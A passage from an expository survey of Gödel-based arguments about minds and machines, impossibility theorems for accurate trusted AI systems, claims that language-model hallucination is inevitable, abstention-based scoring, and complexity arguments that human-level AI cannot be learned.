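But the machine could make the same inference if it received the same assurance, since it can already prove the "if" statement. Lucas would object that the assurance turns it into a different machine, but by that standard it also turns Lucas into a different reasoner. Avron (2020), in *The Problematic Nature of Gödel's Disjunctions and Lucas-Penrose's Theses*, describes a similar case in which Lucas learns that everything he could have known about arithmetic at some earlier time matched the theorems of a certain formal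 system. He could then accept Gödel sentences that he couldn't have known before, but this would show only that his mind had changed since then.

### Being a machine without knowing which one

Lucas can write down the Gödel sentence of the machine he supposedly is only if he knows its program. Paul Benacerraf pointed out in 1967 that a program equivalent to a person's mind might be far too complicated for that person to understand, so people might be machines without being able to tell which machines they are.

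Lucas answered that other mathematicians and computers could help him work out the Gödel sentence. They probably could if someone gave them the program, because constructing the sentence is a mechanical task. But he would also need a reason to believe that the program was consistent, and their help wouldn't give him one.

David Lewis objected in 1969 that Lucas had no general way to recognise all the truths that repeated use of his recipe would produce. Lucas replied that he needed only one truth that he could see and the machine couldn't prove. One is enough to show that he differs from a particular machine, but some other machine will have that truth as an axiom. To show that he is not a machine at all, Lucas has to see a truth that the very machine he might be can't prove, which brings back Benacerraf's objection.

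### Penrose's first version

Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), using Turing's theorem as well as Gödel's. Suppose one procedure combines all the methods mathematicians have for showing that a program never stops. Given a program and an input, the procedure stops only if it has shown that the program would run forever on that input, and it is never wrong.

The argument behind the halting theorem applies to this procedure too. A program built like Contrary, which defeats any supposed halting predictor, never stops. The procedure can't show this, but we can by following the argument.

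Penrose concluded that mathematicians do not find truths by using an algorithm that they could know to be sound, meaning never wrong. The conclusion is limited to such algorithms because his argument requires us to know that a particular program never stops, and we know that only if we know that the algorithm is sound. Koellner accepts the conclusion but points out that mathematicians could still be using an unsound algorithm, or a sound one that nobody could know to be sound.

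Penrose doubted that such an algorithm could stay hidden. He held that a correct argument that convinces one mathematician will convince any other who fully grasps it, and inferred that an algorithm behind their judgements would have to be common to all of them. Avron replies that mathematicians do disagree about which proofs to accept. Some reject proofs that assume every statement is either true or false, and some claim to see that certain enormous infinite sets exist while others do not.

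Suppose a mathematician is sure of an axiom about such sets and Penrose is not. The mathematician can then be sure that set theory with this axiom is consistent, which is a universal arithmetic statement that Penrose can't claim to know. By Penrose's own reasoning, Avron argues, the mathematician's mind would surpass his.

Feferman found many technical mistakes in the account of Gödel's theorems in Penrose's next book. For example, Penrose wrongly claimed that adding a true Gödel sentence to a consistent system always produces another consistent system. Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so it remains consistent when we add the false axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent". The new system's Gödel sentence is true, and it implies that the new system is consistent. Peano arithmetic is part of that system, so it must be consistent too, which contradicts the false axiom. Adding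 the Gödel sentence therefore makes the new system inconsistent.

Feferman didn't think these mistakes were enough to refute Penrose's case. He too considered a computational model of the mind extremely implausible, but he thought the argument from Gödel did nothing to support that conclusion. He thought a better reason to doubt the model was that people don't find proofs by generating them one after another. But this only describes how mathematicians work, so it doesn't show that no program could produce the same theorems.

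### Penrose's new argument

In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), Penrose offered a second argument, which doesn't require people to know which machine they are. The version below follows Stern's reconstruction in *Penrose's New Argument and Paradox*. "I am F" means that the statements I can prove are exactly the theorems of the formal system F.

1. Whatever I can prove is true. So if I am F, then F is sound.
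2. Let F′ be F with "I am F" added as an axiom. If I am F, that axiom is true, so F′ is sound as well.
3. So if I am F, the Gödel sentence of F′ is true and F′ can't prove it.
4. I have just proved the statement "if I am F, the Gödel sentence of F′ is true". If I am F, then F proves everything that I can prove, including this statement.
5. F′ contains that statement and also the axiom "I am F", so F′ proves its own Gödel sentence. This contradicts step 3.
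6. So I am not F. Since F could have been any formal system, I am not a machine.

The argument is ingenious because it only supposes that I am F. But its first step assumes I can know that everything I can prove is true. The philosopher David Chalmers showed in 1995 that this assumption leads to a contradiction even without any mention of machines.

The sentence "I can never prove this sentence" leads to a contradiction. If I could prove it, it would be true, and then I couldn't prove it. So I can't prove it. But that is what the sentence states, so I have just proved it. This contradiction needs only two principles, and Penrose's argument uses both: whatever I can prove is true, and when I have proved something, I can know that I can prove it.

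Anything follows from contradictory principles, including the conclusion that people are machines. So Penrose's contradiction gives no reason to reject "I am F" rather than one of the principles. The logicians John Myhill and Richard Montague had published versions of this paradox in the early 1960s.

Restricting the principles, for instance to statements of arithmetic, can avoid the paradox. But that restriction would also block Penrose's argument, because "I am F" is a statement about what I can prove. Stewart Shapiro examined the usual restrictions in 2003 and found that each either breaks a step of the argument or relies on an assumption that a mechanist can reject. Stern reaches a similar conclusion about versions that use an explicit notion of truth, because the principles they need are inconsistent even when he limits several of them to sentences that don't contain the word "true".

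Others doubt that mathematicians are sound. Drew McDermott gives the example of Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. Mathematicians accepted the proof for 11 years until Percy Heawood found the error. Penrose replied that his argument concerns only what mathematicians hold to be "unassailably" true, and that they can correct their other mistakes by their own standards. McDermott found this too vague. Kempe's proof presumably seemed unassailable to the people who accepted it, and a standard that mathematicians can apply only after an error is found doesn't help them decide what to trust now.

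### Penrose's physical proposal

If the mind does something that no machine can, and the mind depends on the brain, then some process in the brain must be non-computable. Penrose looked for one in quantum mechanics. A quantum system can be in a combination of several states, but measuring it always gives only one. Penrose proposed that gravity causes this change and that no algorithm could calculate the outcome. He and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff suggested that this change happens in microtubules, tiny protein tubes that help cells keep their shape.

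One difficulty is that brains are warm and wet, which quickly destroys delicate quantum states. In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark estimated that such a state in a microtubule would last about 10⁻¹³ seconds, while nerve cells take a thousandth of a second or more to act. Hameroff and colleagues disputed his assumptions and calculated much longer times. In 2020 a team led by Sandro Donadi reported on an experiment under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy that looked for the faint radiation predicted by the simplest theory in which gravity causes quantum states to collapse. They didn't find it, which ruled out that theory but not others that predict less radiation or none.

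Supporters have some evidence that microtubules matter. In 2024 Michael Wiest's group at Wellesley College reported that rats given a drug that binds to microtubules took about a minute longer to lose consciousness under an anaesthetic. But even proof that the brain relies on quantum effects wouldn't be enough for Penrose, because a Turing machine can simulate ordinary quantum mechanics, however slowly. He needs new, non-computable physics, and no experiment has found any. The best reason he offered for expecting it was the argument from Gödel, so using the physics to support that argument would be circular.

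### Gödel's disjunction

Gödel himself drew a more cautious conclusion. In a 1951 lecture he argued that either the human mind infinitely surpasses every finite machine, even in pure mathematics, or there are mathematical problems that the mind can never solve, or both. Philosophers call this Gödel's disjunction. By "mind" he meant the mind of a single, idealised person who has an unlimited lifespan and makes no mistakes.

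A statement is absolutely provable if such a mind could prove it by any means, not just from a fixed list of axioms. Suppose a machine could list exactly the absolutely provable statements. These are all true, so the machine corresponds to a sound formal system, and some arithmetical truth is missing from its theorems. The mind can't prove that truth, because it proves only what the machine lists, and can't refute it, because it proves only truths. So if the mind is a machine, some problems are absolutely unsolvable.

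Gödel saw that this doesn't settle whether the mind is a machine. He allowed that some finite rule might produce everything that people can prove. If so, people could never know with mathematical certainty that everything the rule produced was correct, and their failure to understand their own workings would seem to them like a sign that their minds were inexhaustible. Benacerraf made much the same point sixteen years later.

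Gödel privately believed that the mind is not a machine and that it can solve every mathematical problem. He thought it would become possible to prove that the mind is not a machine once logicians had resolved the paradoxes about notions that can apply to themselves, such as provability.

He also thought that either half of the disjunction would count against materialism. If the mind surpasses every machine, it seems to be more than the brain, which he regarded as a finite machine. If some problems are unsolvable, mathematics can't be a human creation, because creators must know everything about what they create. The second inference is weak, because programmers often have no idea what their programs will do, and the halting theorem shows that there is no general method for finding out.

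### What Koellner proved about the disjunction

Koellner's two papers from 2018 replace informal talk about minds with exact axioms. The first uses a system called EAT, which adds axioms about truth and absolute provability to Peano arithmetic. Under these axioms, the mind can prove every truth of pure logic and whatever follows from things it can prove. Everything it can prove is true, and if it can prove a statement, it can also prove that the statement is provable.

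No person could do all this, since most truths of logic are too long to read. Koellner assumes a mind that could, to be charitable to Lucas and Penrose. If their conclusion doesn't follow even for a mind this powerful, it won't follow from more modest assumptions.

The table gives the main results, most of which William Reinhardt had proved in the 1980s. In it, "is a machine" means that some machine produces exactly the mathematical statements that the mind can prove.

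| Claim | Result in EAT | Who proved it |
|---|---|---|
| The mind is not a machine, or some truths of arithmetic are beyond it | EAT proves this | Reinhardt |
| There is a particular machine that the mind knows itself to be | EAT refutes this | Reinhardt |
| The mind is a machine | EAT can't refute this | Reinhardt |
| The mind knows that it is some machine or other | EAT can't refute this | Carlson |

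EAT proves Gödel's disjunction, but it doesn't prove that the mind is not a machine. It can't prove that the mind is a machine either, because all its axioms hold if "the mind can prove it" means "it is true". On that reading the mind is not a machine, since no machine can list all the truths of arithmetic.

The second and fourth rows of the table are easy to confuse, and Koellner suspects that this confusion misled Lucas and Penrose. Someone can know that one of the tickets in a lottery will win without knowing which one. Similarly, a mind could know that it is a machine without being able to know which machine it is.

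Penrose's new argument can't be carried out in EAT, because it needs a notion of truth that can apply to sentences about truth, and EAT's can't. *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II* (Koellner 2018) therefore uses a stronger system called DTK, whose notion of truth can apply to such sentences. DTK avoids paradox by treating some of them as indeterminate, meaning neither true nor false. To show in DTK that the mind knows a sentence, one has to prove both the sentence and that it is determinate.

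Koellner shows that Gödel's disjunction is provable in the formal system DTK but that Penrose's argument is not valid there. He also shows that DTK can neither prove nor refute the claim that the mind is a machine, and that the same is true of the claim that some truths are beyond the mind's reach. These results still hold when he strengthens the axioms about absolute provability. He gives reasons to think that no plausible change to the theory of truth would help, but he doesn't prove this for every such theory.

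In *A Note on Gödel's First Disjunct Formalised in DTK System*, Corradini and Galvan (2024) explain that the result that DTK can't prove the mind to be different from every machine holds only when "I am F" is limited to statements of arithmetic. If "I am F" also covers statements about truth and provability, DTK does prove that no machine F matches the mind. But that conclusion is indeterminate, so DTK doesn't justify calling it true.

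Another theory of truth, KF, gives a result that looks better for Lucas and Penrose. *Proving that the Mind is Not a Machine?* (Stern 2018) uses KF and assumes that every machine under consideration follows classical logic. Classical logic proves everything of the form "A or not A", so such a machine proves "this sentence is not true, or it is not the case that this sentence is not true", where "this sentence" refers to the part before the comma. KF doesn't count this statement as true. The mind proves only truths, so it doesn't prove the statement and therefore differs from every such machine.

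In this case the mind proves one thing fewer than the machine, whereas Lucas and Penrose meant to show that the mind surpasses it. The argument's conclusion is also not true according to KF, even though KF proves it. Stern finds the argument unconvincing because it exploits an odd feature of the theory.

### Whether "absolute provability" means anything definite

All these results assume that there is a definite collection of statements that an idealised mind could prove. Avron thinks that there is no such collection, and that Gödel was therefore wrong to call his disjunction a "mathematically established fact".

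The disjunction has a purely mathematical version, which is nearly trivial. No formal system has exactly the truths of arithmetic as its theorems. So any set of arithmetical statements either differs from the set of all arithmetical truths or is not the set of theorems of any formal system. This becomes a claim about people only if the set is taken to be "the statements that a human mind could prove", and no theorem shows that this phrase defines a set. Avron notes that substituting "the statements that a machine could prove" would give an equally valid disjunction.

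One problem is that certainty in mathematics comes in degrees. A few mathematicians fully trust only reasoning about finite objects. Most accept the standard axioms of set theory, and some accept much stronger ones. What people can prove depends on which standard is used, and assuming an unlimited lifespan doesn't determine which standard is right.

Another problem is whose mind to idealise, and at what age. Gödel couldn't have proved his theorems at four. Avron suspects that Archimedes, working alone, might never have found them even if he had lived for ever, because the mathematics of his time lacked the number zero. If the idealised mind can learn from other people, what it can prove depends on who teaches it. The philosopher George Boolos, whom Feferman quotes with approval, thought it far from obvious what it means to call the human mind a Turing machine.

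Koellner is also sceptical about the terms of the debate, although he adopts them for the sake of argument. His axioms make it possible to check exactly which conclusions follow from which assumptions, but they don't show that anything in the world satisfies those axioms.

### Idealised minds and actual people

Even if someone found a sound argument that no machine matches the idealised mind, it would apply only to a reasoner who never dies, forgets or makes a mistake. David Boyer pointed out in 1983 that a real person produces only finitely many statements in a lifetime, so some machine could produce the same ones. Lucas answered that he was concerned with what people could do, not with what they happen to do. That is a fair reply in a debate about the nature of the mind, but it means his argument doesn't show whether people or computers will prove more theorems.

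Actual people also have ordinary reasons to believe that a system is consistent. Avron is highly confident that standard set theory is consistent because the world's best mathematicians have worked with it for over a century without finding a contradiction. That is good evidence but not a proof, and a machine with access to the same record could weigh it too. Actual machines also don't have to be fixed lists of axioms. Avron notes that robots already change through experience and teaching, and he sees nothing in Gödel's theorem to stop a future robot from having the mathematical abilities that Gödel had in his twenties.

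Even in the idealised case, a difference between minds and machines need not favour minds. Corradini and Galvan point out that a machine could differ from the mind by proving statements of arithmetic that the mind can't. They argue that the mind could then never know that the machine was consistent. This claim is too strong, because a consistent system can prove false statements, as Peano arithmetic does with the added axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. But the claim is correct for universal arithmetic statements, because a consistent system that includes arithmetic can't prove a false one. If the mind knew that the machine was consistent, it could accept any universal statement the machine proved, so that statement would no longer be beyond it.

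## Whether a reasoner can be complete, never wrong and trusted

Lucas wanted the mechanist to vouch for the machine's consistency, because without that assurance he couldn't conclude that its Gödel sentence was true. Panigrahy and Sharan make the assurance an explicit assumption, which they call trust, and prove that no AI system can be accurate, trusted and human-level at once. They published the theorem in 2025 and presented it in 2026 at the Symposium on Foundations of Responsible Computing.

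### The definitions

An accurate system never gives a wrong answer, though it may abstain, for example by outputting "don't know". If the system uses chance, every answer it has any probability of giving must be correct.

A group of people trusts a system if each of them assumes it is accurate. Their assumption may rest on a proof, testing or both, and it may be false. A system can also be accurate without anyone having good reason to think so.

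"Human-level" has the strict meaning described at the start, so the system must have some chance of solving every instance for which any person has a provably correct solution.

### A program that forces the system to abstain

The main task in the paper is to check whether a program is well-behaved, meaning that it stops on every input. For any system that always outputs something and doesn't use randomness, Panigrahy and Sharan write a program that runs the system on the program's own text. The program loops forever if the system outputs "well-behaved" and stops if the system outputs anything else, including "don't know".

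1. If the system output "well-behaved", the program would loop and the system would be wrong. An accurate system therefore doesn't output this.
2. Whatever else the system outputs, the program stops. So the program is well-behaved.
3. "Not well-behaved" would therefore also be wrong, which leaves only "don't know".

Anyone who assumes that the system is accurate can follow these steps to prove that the program stops. The system can't give this answer, because doing so would make the answer false. People can therefore solve an instance that the system can't, so the system is not human-level.

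In this simple case the users don't need to trust the system. They can run the program and wait for it to stop. The system can't do this, because running the program would mean running itself on the question it is still working on.

Trust matters in the full proof, which also covers systems that use chance or sometimes run forever. The program in this proof takes two inputs, the text of some program P and a record that supposedly shows, step by step, how the system examined P. If the record is not genuine or doesn't end in "well-behaved", the program stops. Otherwise it runs P on the same two inputs and outputs the result with "Not" in front.

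If the system is accurate, this program stops on every input, because it runs P only when the system has classified P as well-behaved. Nobody could confirm this by running the program, since there are infinitely many inputs, but users who trust the system can prove it in a few lines.

Suppose some genuine record ended with the accurate system classifying this program as well-behaved. Given its own text and that record, the program would have to return its own output with "Not" in front, which is impossible. So no such record exists, and the system has no chance of giving the right answer.

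The argument also applies to planning. A program's run can serve as a puzzle in which each state is a position, each step is a move, and stopping is the goal. Every accurate, trusted system that doesn't use chance outputs "don't know" for some puzzle that its users can prove has no solution.

### What the users can assume and the system can't

The system could prove the statement "if this system is accurate, the program stops". The users can conclude that the program stops only because they assume the system is accurate. Putnam made the same point against Lucas, but Panigrahy and Sharan state the assumption openly. If the system isn't accurate, the users' argument doesn't prove anything.

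The system can't safely assume its own accuracy, as its users do. If it did, and followed their argument to output "well-behaved", the program would loop. This is related to Löb's theorem. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) informally summarises the theorem as meaning that a consistent formal system can't, in general, prove its own soundness.

But the user could also be another AI system. If it assumes the first system is accurate, it can output "well-behaved" for the first system's program, and it will be right as long as that assumption is true. The theorem therefore distinguishes a system from whoever trusts it, whether that is a person or a machine.

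### The version with a time limit

Whether a program stops within T steps is decidable, but a similar argument applies. Panigrahy and Sharan write a program that runs the system on this question about the program itself. If the system outputs "does not stop within T steps", the program stops at once. Otherwise it loops for ever.

If the system is accurate, the program doesn't stop within T steps, because it can stop only after the system outputs that the program won't. Apart from running the system, the program needs only a small fixed number of steps, c. If the system gave that answer before step T − c, the program would stop before step T and the answer would be wrong. So an accurate system must either abstain or work for almost T steps.

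The users' proof stays equally short however large T is. If T is 10^120, Lloyd's estimate of all the operations the observable universe could have performed, a user who trusts the system can finish the proof in a few minutes, but the system never could. This resembles Gödel's speed-up theorem, in which a statement about the length of proofs of that same statement is very hard to prove in one system and easy in a stronger one.

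### The version for calibrated systems

Panigrahy and Sharan also consider systems that may sometimes be wrong, as long as they are calibrated. In this setting, the programs may toss coins. A system is calibrated if, for every program on which it does not always abstain, the probability that it outputs "halts" is within 0.25 of the probability that the program halts, and likewise for "does not halt".

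In this version, the program repeatedly runs the system on the program's own text to find out whether the system outputs "halts" more or less than half the time. The program loops for ever if the answer is more than half, and halts if it is less. The comparison is right at least 99 per cent of the time, unless the system outputs "halts" exactly half the time, in which case the comparison usually never finishes.

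If the system outputs "halts" 70 per cent of the time, the program almost certainly loops. At 30 per cent, the program almost certainly halts. At exactly 50 per cent, it usually runs for ever because the comparison doesn't finish. No frequency above zero is within 0.25 of the program's probability of halting. So a calibrated system never outputs "halts" for this program, which therefore halts with a probability of at least 99 per cent.

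Panigrahy and Sharan conclude that the system always abstains on the program, but their proof doesn't quite show this. Their definition of calibration allows a gap of 0.25, so the system could output "does not halt" about a quarter of the time and still count as calibrated. Either way, it never gives the right answer.

This kind of calibration is also much stricter than the usual kind. A weather forecaster normally counts as calibrated if it rains on about 70 per cent of the days with a 70 per cent forecast, even if some of those forecasts were poor. Panigrahy and Sharan require a close match for every program. A system calibrated only on average could get their program wrong and still be calibrated in the usual sense.

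### The same puzzle for a person

A puzzle like this is easy to build for a person. Suppose Ada never makes a false prediction, though she may decline to make one. She has a lamp with two buttons, "on" and "off", for predicting whether it will be on in a minute. An engineer has wired the lamp to stay off if she presses "on", and to come on if she presses "off" or presses nothing.

Pressing either button would make Ada wrong, so she presses neither, and the lamp comes on. Her colleague Ben, who assumes that Ada is never wrong, can work this out beforehand and write down "on". By Panigrahy and Sharan's standard, Ada is not at Ben's level. If Ben is equally careful and Ada trusts him, a second lamp with buttons for Ben shows that he is not at her level either.

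Whiteley made this point with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula", which puts Lucas in the same position as Ada. In his reply to Lucas, *Minds, Machines and Godel* (1962), Whiteley wrote that he didn't expect "a kind of logical conjuring-trick" to settle whether mechanism is true.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Douglas Hofstadter argued that we would not even believe such a sentence about ourselves, while J. E. Martin and K. H. Engleman defended Lucas against him. They thought Lucas could recognise the sentence as true without being able to assert it. The lamp example supports them on this point, since Ada can know that the lamp will come on even though she can't press the button for that answer without changing what happens.

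The same may be true of an AI system. The theorem limits what the system outputs, not what it can work out. A system could output "don't know" and also record, in a file the program doesn't read, that the program will stop. Panigrahy and Sharan could write a new program that also reads the file, but the system's "don't know" about the first program would still not have come from a failure to understand it.

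So even an idealised mathematician who never makes a mistake, and whose colleagues know this, would not count as "human-level". The definition is therefore a poor test of whether machines reason as well as people.

### Replies to the objections

Panigrahy and Sharan accept that their theorem is about worst cases and that a system could still solve a vast number of interesting instances. They reply that Gödel's and Turing's theorems were also about worst cases and were still worth knowing. More speculatively, they suggest that programs may plausibly call the AI system that is examining them once such systems have general-purpose abilities. But such a program would make the system wrong only if it also did the opposite of what the system predicted, which is unlikely unless someone designs it to.

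The theorem extends to other questions about what programs do, including whether they ever enter a "harmful" state. An attacker could write software that runs a safety checker on itself and causes harm only if the checker passes it. In the 1980s Fred Cohen used a program like this to prove that no detector can correctly classify every program as a virus or not. An accurate checker would abstain on such a program, and a cautious user could refuse to run anything the checker hadn't passed.

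If an accurate checker passes a particular program, that program is certain to be safe in the sense the checker tests. Brcic and Yampolskiy therefore overgeneralise when they conclude that impossibility theorems of this kind rule out 100 per cent guarantees of security.

Another objection is that engineers could train the system to solve its own puzzle, or add an axiom if the system works from axioms. Panigrahy and Sharan reply that the improved system would have a new puzzle of its own. They are right, and Lucas made the same reply about machines with extra Gödel sentences. Panigrahy and Sharan stress that they are claiming only that people can solve some instances that an accurate, trusted system can't, not that human reasoning is superior. But an AI system that trusted Ada could solve the puzzle that she can't, so there are also instances that an AI system can solve and a person can't.

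### The claim that language models must hallucinate

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, sometimes output plausible falsehoods, which researchers call hallucinations. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) argues that no training method can eliminate them. The paper defines a "formal world" in which every question has exactly one correct answer. In this world, a model hallucinates if it gets at least one question wrong at every stage of its training.

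The proof uses a diagonal argument. It lists models in one direction and questions in the other, and then chooses the correct answers so that every model gets something wrong. With three models and three yes-or-no questions, the list might look like this:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **yes** | no | yes |
| Model 2 | no | **no** | yes |
| Model 3 | yes | yes | **yes** |
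| Correct answer | no | yes | no |

Each correct answer is the opposite of the bold one above it, so every model makes at least one mistake. The same method works for an endless list that includes every training stage of every model. If questions can have more than two possible answers, the correct answer to each question can differ from the answers of all the models up to that point in the list. Every model is then wrong about infinitely many questions.

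The argument is valid, but its correct answers are derived from the models' outputs, not from facts about the world. There is no reason to think that people's birthdays or the melting points of metals follow the same pattern. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) repeats the argument and acknowledges that the argument depends on assuming a correct answer defined outside the list of models.

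Xu and colleagues argue that the result applies to actual models because their formal world is part of the real one. They also list problems that a model with limited time can't always solve, such as Presburger arithmetic. Those limits are real, but a model can respond by abstaining. Xu and colleagues concede that a model that never answers never hallucinates. Taken literally, though, their definition counts even "I don't know" as a hallucination if the correct answer is something else.

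A model can also be wrong about infinitely many questions and still hardly ever be wrong. Suppose it correctly answers every question of up to 1,000 words, and only one question in a billion is longer. It could get every longer question wrong and still make only one mistake per billion questions. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) proves that enough good training data can make the probability of an error as small as desired, even when the diagonal argument applies. The proof assumes nothing about patterns in the correct answers, so the amount of data needed could be impractically large, but the errors would then be due to a shortage of data rather than the diagonal argument.

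### Abstaining instead of guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple system that never hallucinates. It uses a database to answer a limited list of questions, such as the chemical symbol for gold, and a calculator to do arithmetic. It answers "I don't know" to everything else.

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which have completed only the first stage of training, learning to imitate a huge collection of text. A model can't work out some facts, such as birthdays, because they follow no pattern. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the text appear only once, they expect a base model to hallucinate on at least 20 per cent of birthdays. To avoid this, the model would have to answer "I don't know" more often than that answer appears in the text, which would make it a worse imitation.

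Later training could teach models to abstain, but the usual tests reward guessing. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining.

They propose telling models to answer only if their confidence is above a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. With a threshold of 90 per cent, a wrong answer loses nine points. A model that is 80 per cent sure would lose one point on average by answering, since 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, while a model that is 95 per cent sure would gain half a point.

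The threshold determines how many correct answers a model gives up to avoid mistakes. Suppose a model is 99 per cent sure of its answers to 500 questions, 80 per cent sure of 300 and 30 per cent sure of 200, and is right exactly that often.

| Confidence needed to answer | Right | Wrong | "Don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 795 | 205 | 0 |
| More than 50 per cent | 735 | 65 | 200 |
| More than 90 per cent | 495 | 5 | 500 |

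On most current tests, the model would score highest by answering every question, although it would make 41 times as many mistakes as it would with the 90 per cent threshold.

Journalists and researchers sometimes confuse avoiding mistakes with answering everything. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* states that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain, but that accuracy will never reach 100 per cent, because some questions are unanswerable. Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model gets right, so abstaining lowers it. The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will always make things up*, however, reported OpenAI as saying that language models will always hallucinate.

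### Which property to give up

The results differ in what they assume about a system and in what the system then has to give up:

| Result | If the system is | It gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Panigrahy and Sharan | accurate and trusted | answering everything its users can |
| Panigrahy and Sharan | accurate and human-level | being known never to err |
| Xu and colleagues | always answering | never erring |
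| Kalai and colleagues | never erring | answering everything |

Gödel allowed in 1951 that the human mind might be accurate without anyone knowing that it is. Unless it used chance, a human-level system of this kind would have to run for ever on some questions, because if it always gave an output, people could solve its puzzle by running the program, without trusting the system.

Of the three properties, people usually give up never being wrong, and Turing thought an intelligent machine would have to do the same. Panigrahy and Sharan's theorem doesn't rule out a system that is sometimes wrong but can solve every problem that people can.

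Engineers can also combine a fallible system with one that never errs. A language model can propose many proofs, most of them wrong, and a proof assistant rejects every proof that has an invalid step. If the axioms are true and the proof assistant works correctly, the combination never outputs a false theorem, but it may search forever without finding a proof.

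## Arguments that a human-level reasoner cannot be trained or modelled

Even if a machine that reasons as well as people is possible in principle, engineers might have no practical way to train it, or no adequate mathematical model of what they were trying to build. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, sorted well-known arguments against language models by the kind of limit they invoke. The limit may be that no machine can compute what people do, that the computation would take too long, or that a model could never learn it from a feasible amount of data. Many of the arguments were about learning, including several that had seemed to be about a stronger limit.

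### The AI-by-Learning problem

van Rooij and colleagues offer a proof that learning is the obstacle. Their engineer, Dr Ingenia, has perfect data on human behaviour and may use any training method, including those that nobody has invented yet. Each record in the data pairs a situation with something a person did in it. The proof even grants that human thinking is a form of computation, so some program with the right behaviour exists.

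In the formal version, a situation s is a string of n binary digits. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of behaviours that people might show in situation s. Ingenia has to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, for which

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

The fraction on the right is the score that random guessing would get. If there are 1,000 possible behaviours and 20 of them are human-like in each situation, guessing is right 2 per cent of the time. The program has to beat that by the margin ε(n), which can be tiny as long as it doesn't shrink faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. Ingenia's method only has to work with probability δ(n), which can be just as small.

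Van Rooij and colleagues' result, which they call the Ingenia theorem, is that no method solves this problem in polynomial time. Like most results of this kind, it assumes that NP-complete problems have no efficient algorithms, even ones that use chance.

### How the proof works

The proof uses a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. The input is a set of example strings, each labelled 0 or 1, and one of two things is guaranteed to be true. Either some efficient program of at most a given size predicts every label, or no program of that size does noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to determine which. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is NP-hard, even though the two cases are so different.

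1. Suppose that Ingenia has a fast training method that solves AI-by-Learning.
2. Take any instance of Perfect-vs-Chance. Treat each string as a "situation" and its label as the "behaviour", and give these examples to the training method.
3. Run the method many times, test each resulting program on fresh examples and keep the best one. If the method works only one time in a hundred, 500 runs will include a success more than 99 per cent of the time.
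4. If a perfect program exists, the best program will beat chance. If no program of that size can beat chance, the best one will be right only about half the time.
5. Ingenia's method therefore solves Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which contradicts Hirahara's result.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that only looks like a human mind. They add that engineers can't avoid the problem by modelling language, planning and other abilities separately, because a fast way to build the parts and join them would also be a fast way to build the whole.

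### Whether the theorem is about people

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) objects to step 2. Ingenia's method is supposed to learn from human behaviour, but step 2 gives it data that may have nothing to do with people. A method could work well on human behaviour and fail on those data, and then there would be no contradiction in step 5. The contradiction requires a method that works on every set of data that an efficient process can generate. The theorem shows that no such method exists, which computer scientists have known in some form since the 1980s.

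The same proof would show that computers can't learn to recognise images. Every step still holds with "labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a well-known collection, in place of "human behaviour". Yet neural networks have classified those photographs well since 2012. The proof would even show that no program can learn the trivial task of telling whether a picture's average brightness is above or below the midpoint of the scale.

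Human behaviour is highly structured. Chess players make legal moves, for example, and people write mostly grammatical sentences. A training method that suits this structure can succeed where a method for arbitrary data would fail. Image-recognition networks, for instance, detect the same local patterns everywhere in a picture, which suits photographs but would be useless for random dots. Guerzhoy compares the theorem to claiming that a particular formula is hard to solve because satisfiability is NP-complete.

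Van Rooij and colleagues do restrict the data to what an efficient process can generate, and van Rooij has stressed this restriction in public. Guerzhoy replies that it still allows the output of cryptographic functions, which are designed to be unpredictable. Van Rooij and colleagues also say that the real problem must be at least as hard as Ingenia's, because Ingenia has ideal conditions, including perfect data. But Ingenia's problem is harder in another respect, because a solution has to cope with every possible kind of data.

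One possible repair of the proof uses the fact that people can follow many algorithms with pencil and paper, including encryption. If someone encrypts messages by hand with a secret key, no program could learn to predict the results. Guerzhoy accepts this, but prediction is impossible only because the key is missing from the data. A repaired proof would have to be based on unlearnable behaviour that matters for general intelligence.

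If the theorem applied to human behaviour, no feasible training could produce a program that did even slightly better than chance. Yet language models predict the next word of human writing far better than chance, even in texts thousands of words long. Van Rooij and colleagues answer that existing systems look human-like only in careless tests and are wrong in "exponentially many situations". Both claims could be true even if the theorem doesn't apply to human behaviour because, as with hallucinations, a program can be wrong in a vast number of cases and still be right almost always.

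van Rooij and Guest (2026), in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, stand by the theorem and write that the sun will die out before machine learning produces human-level AI. Guerzhoy doesn't claim the opposite. He agrees that nobody has proved that human-level AI is inevitable, and says only that nobody has proved it infeasible.

In his 2026 paper, Guerzhoy adds an argument from evolution. If people are physical systems, then a physical process on Earth produced human-level reasoners. If producing them is intractable, then either P equals NP or something exponentially unlikely happened. This conclusion is hasty, because evolution had to succeed only once, and intractability is a property of an infinite family of problems. But anyone who thinks human-level reasoners are infeasible to produce needs to explain how evolution produced them.

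### Networks that exist but that no algorithm can find

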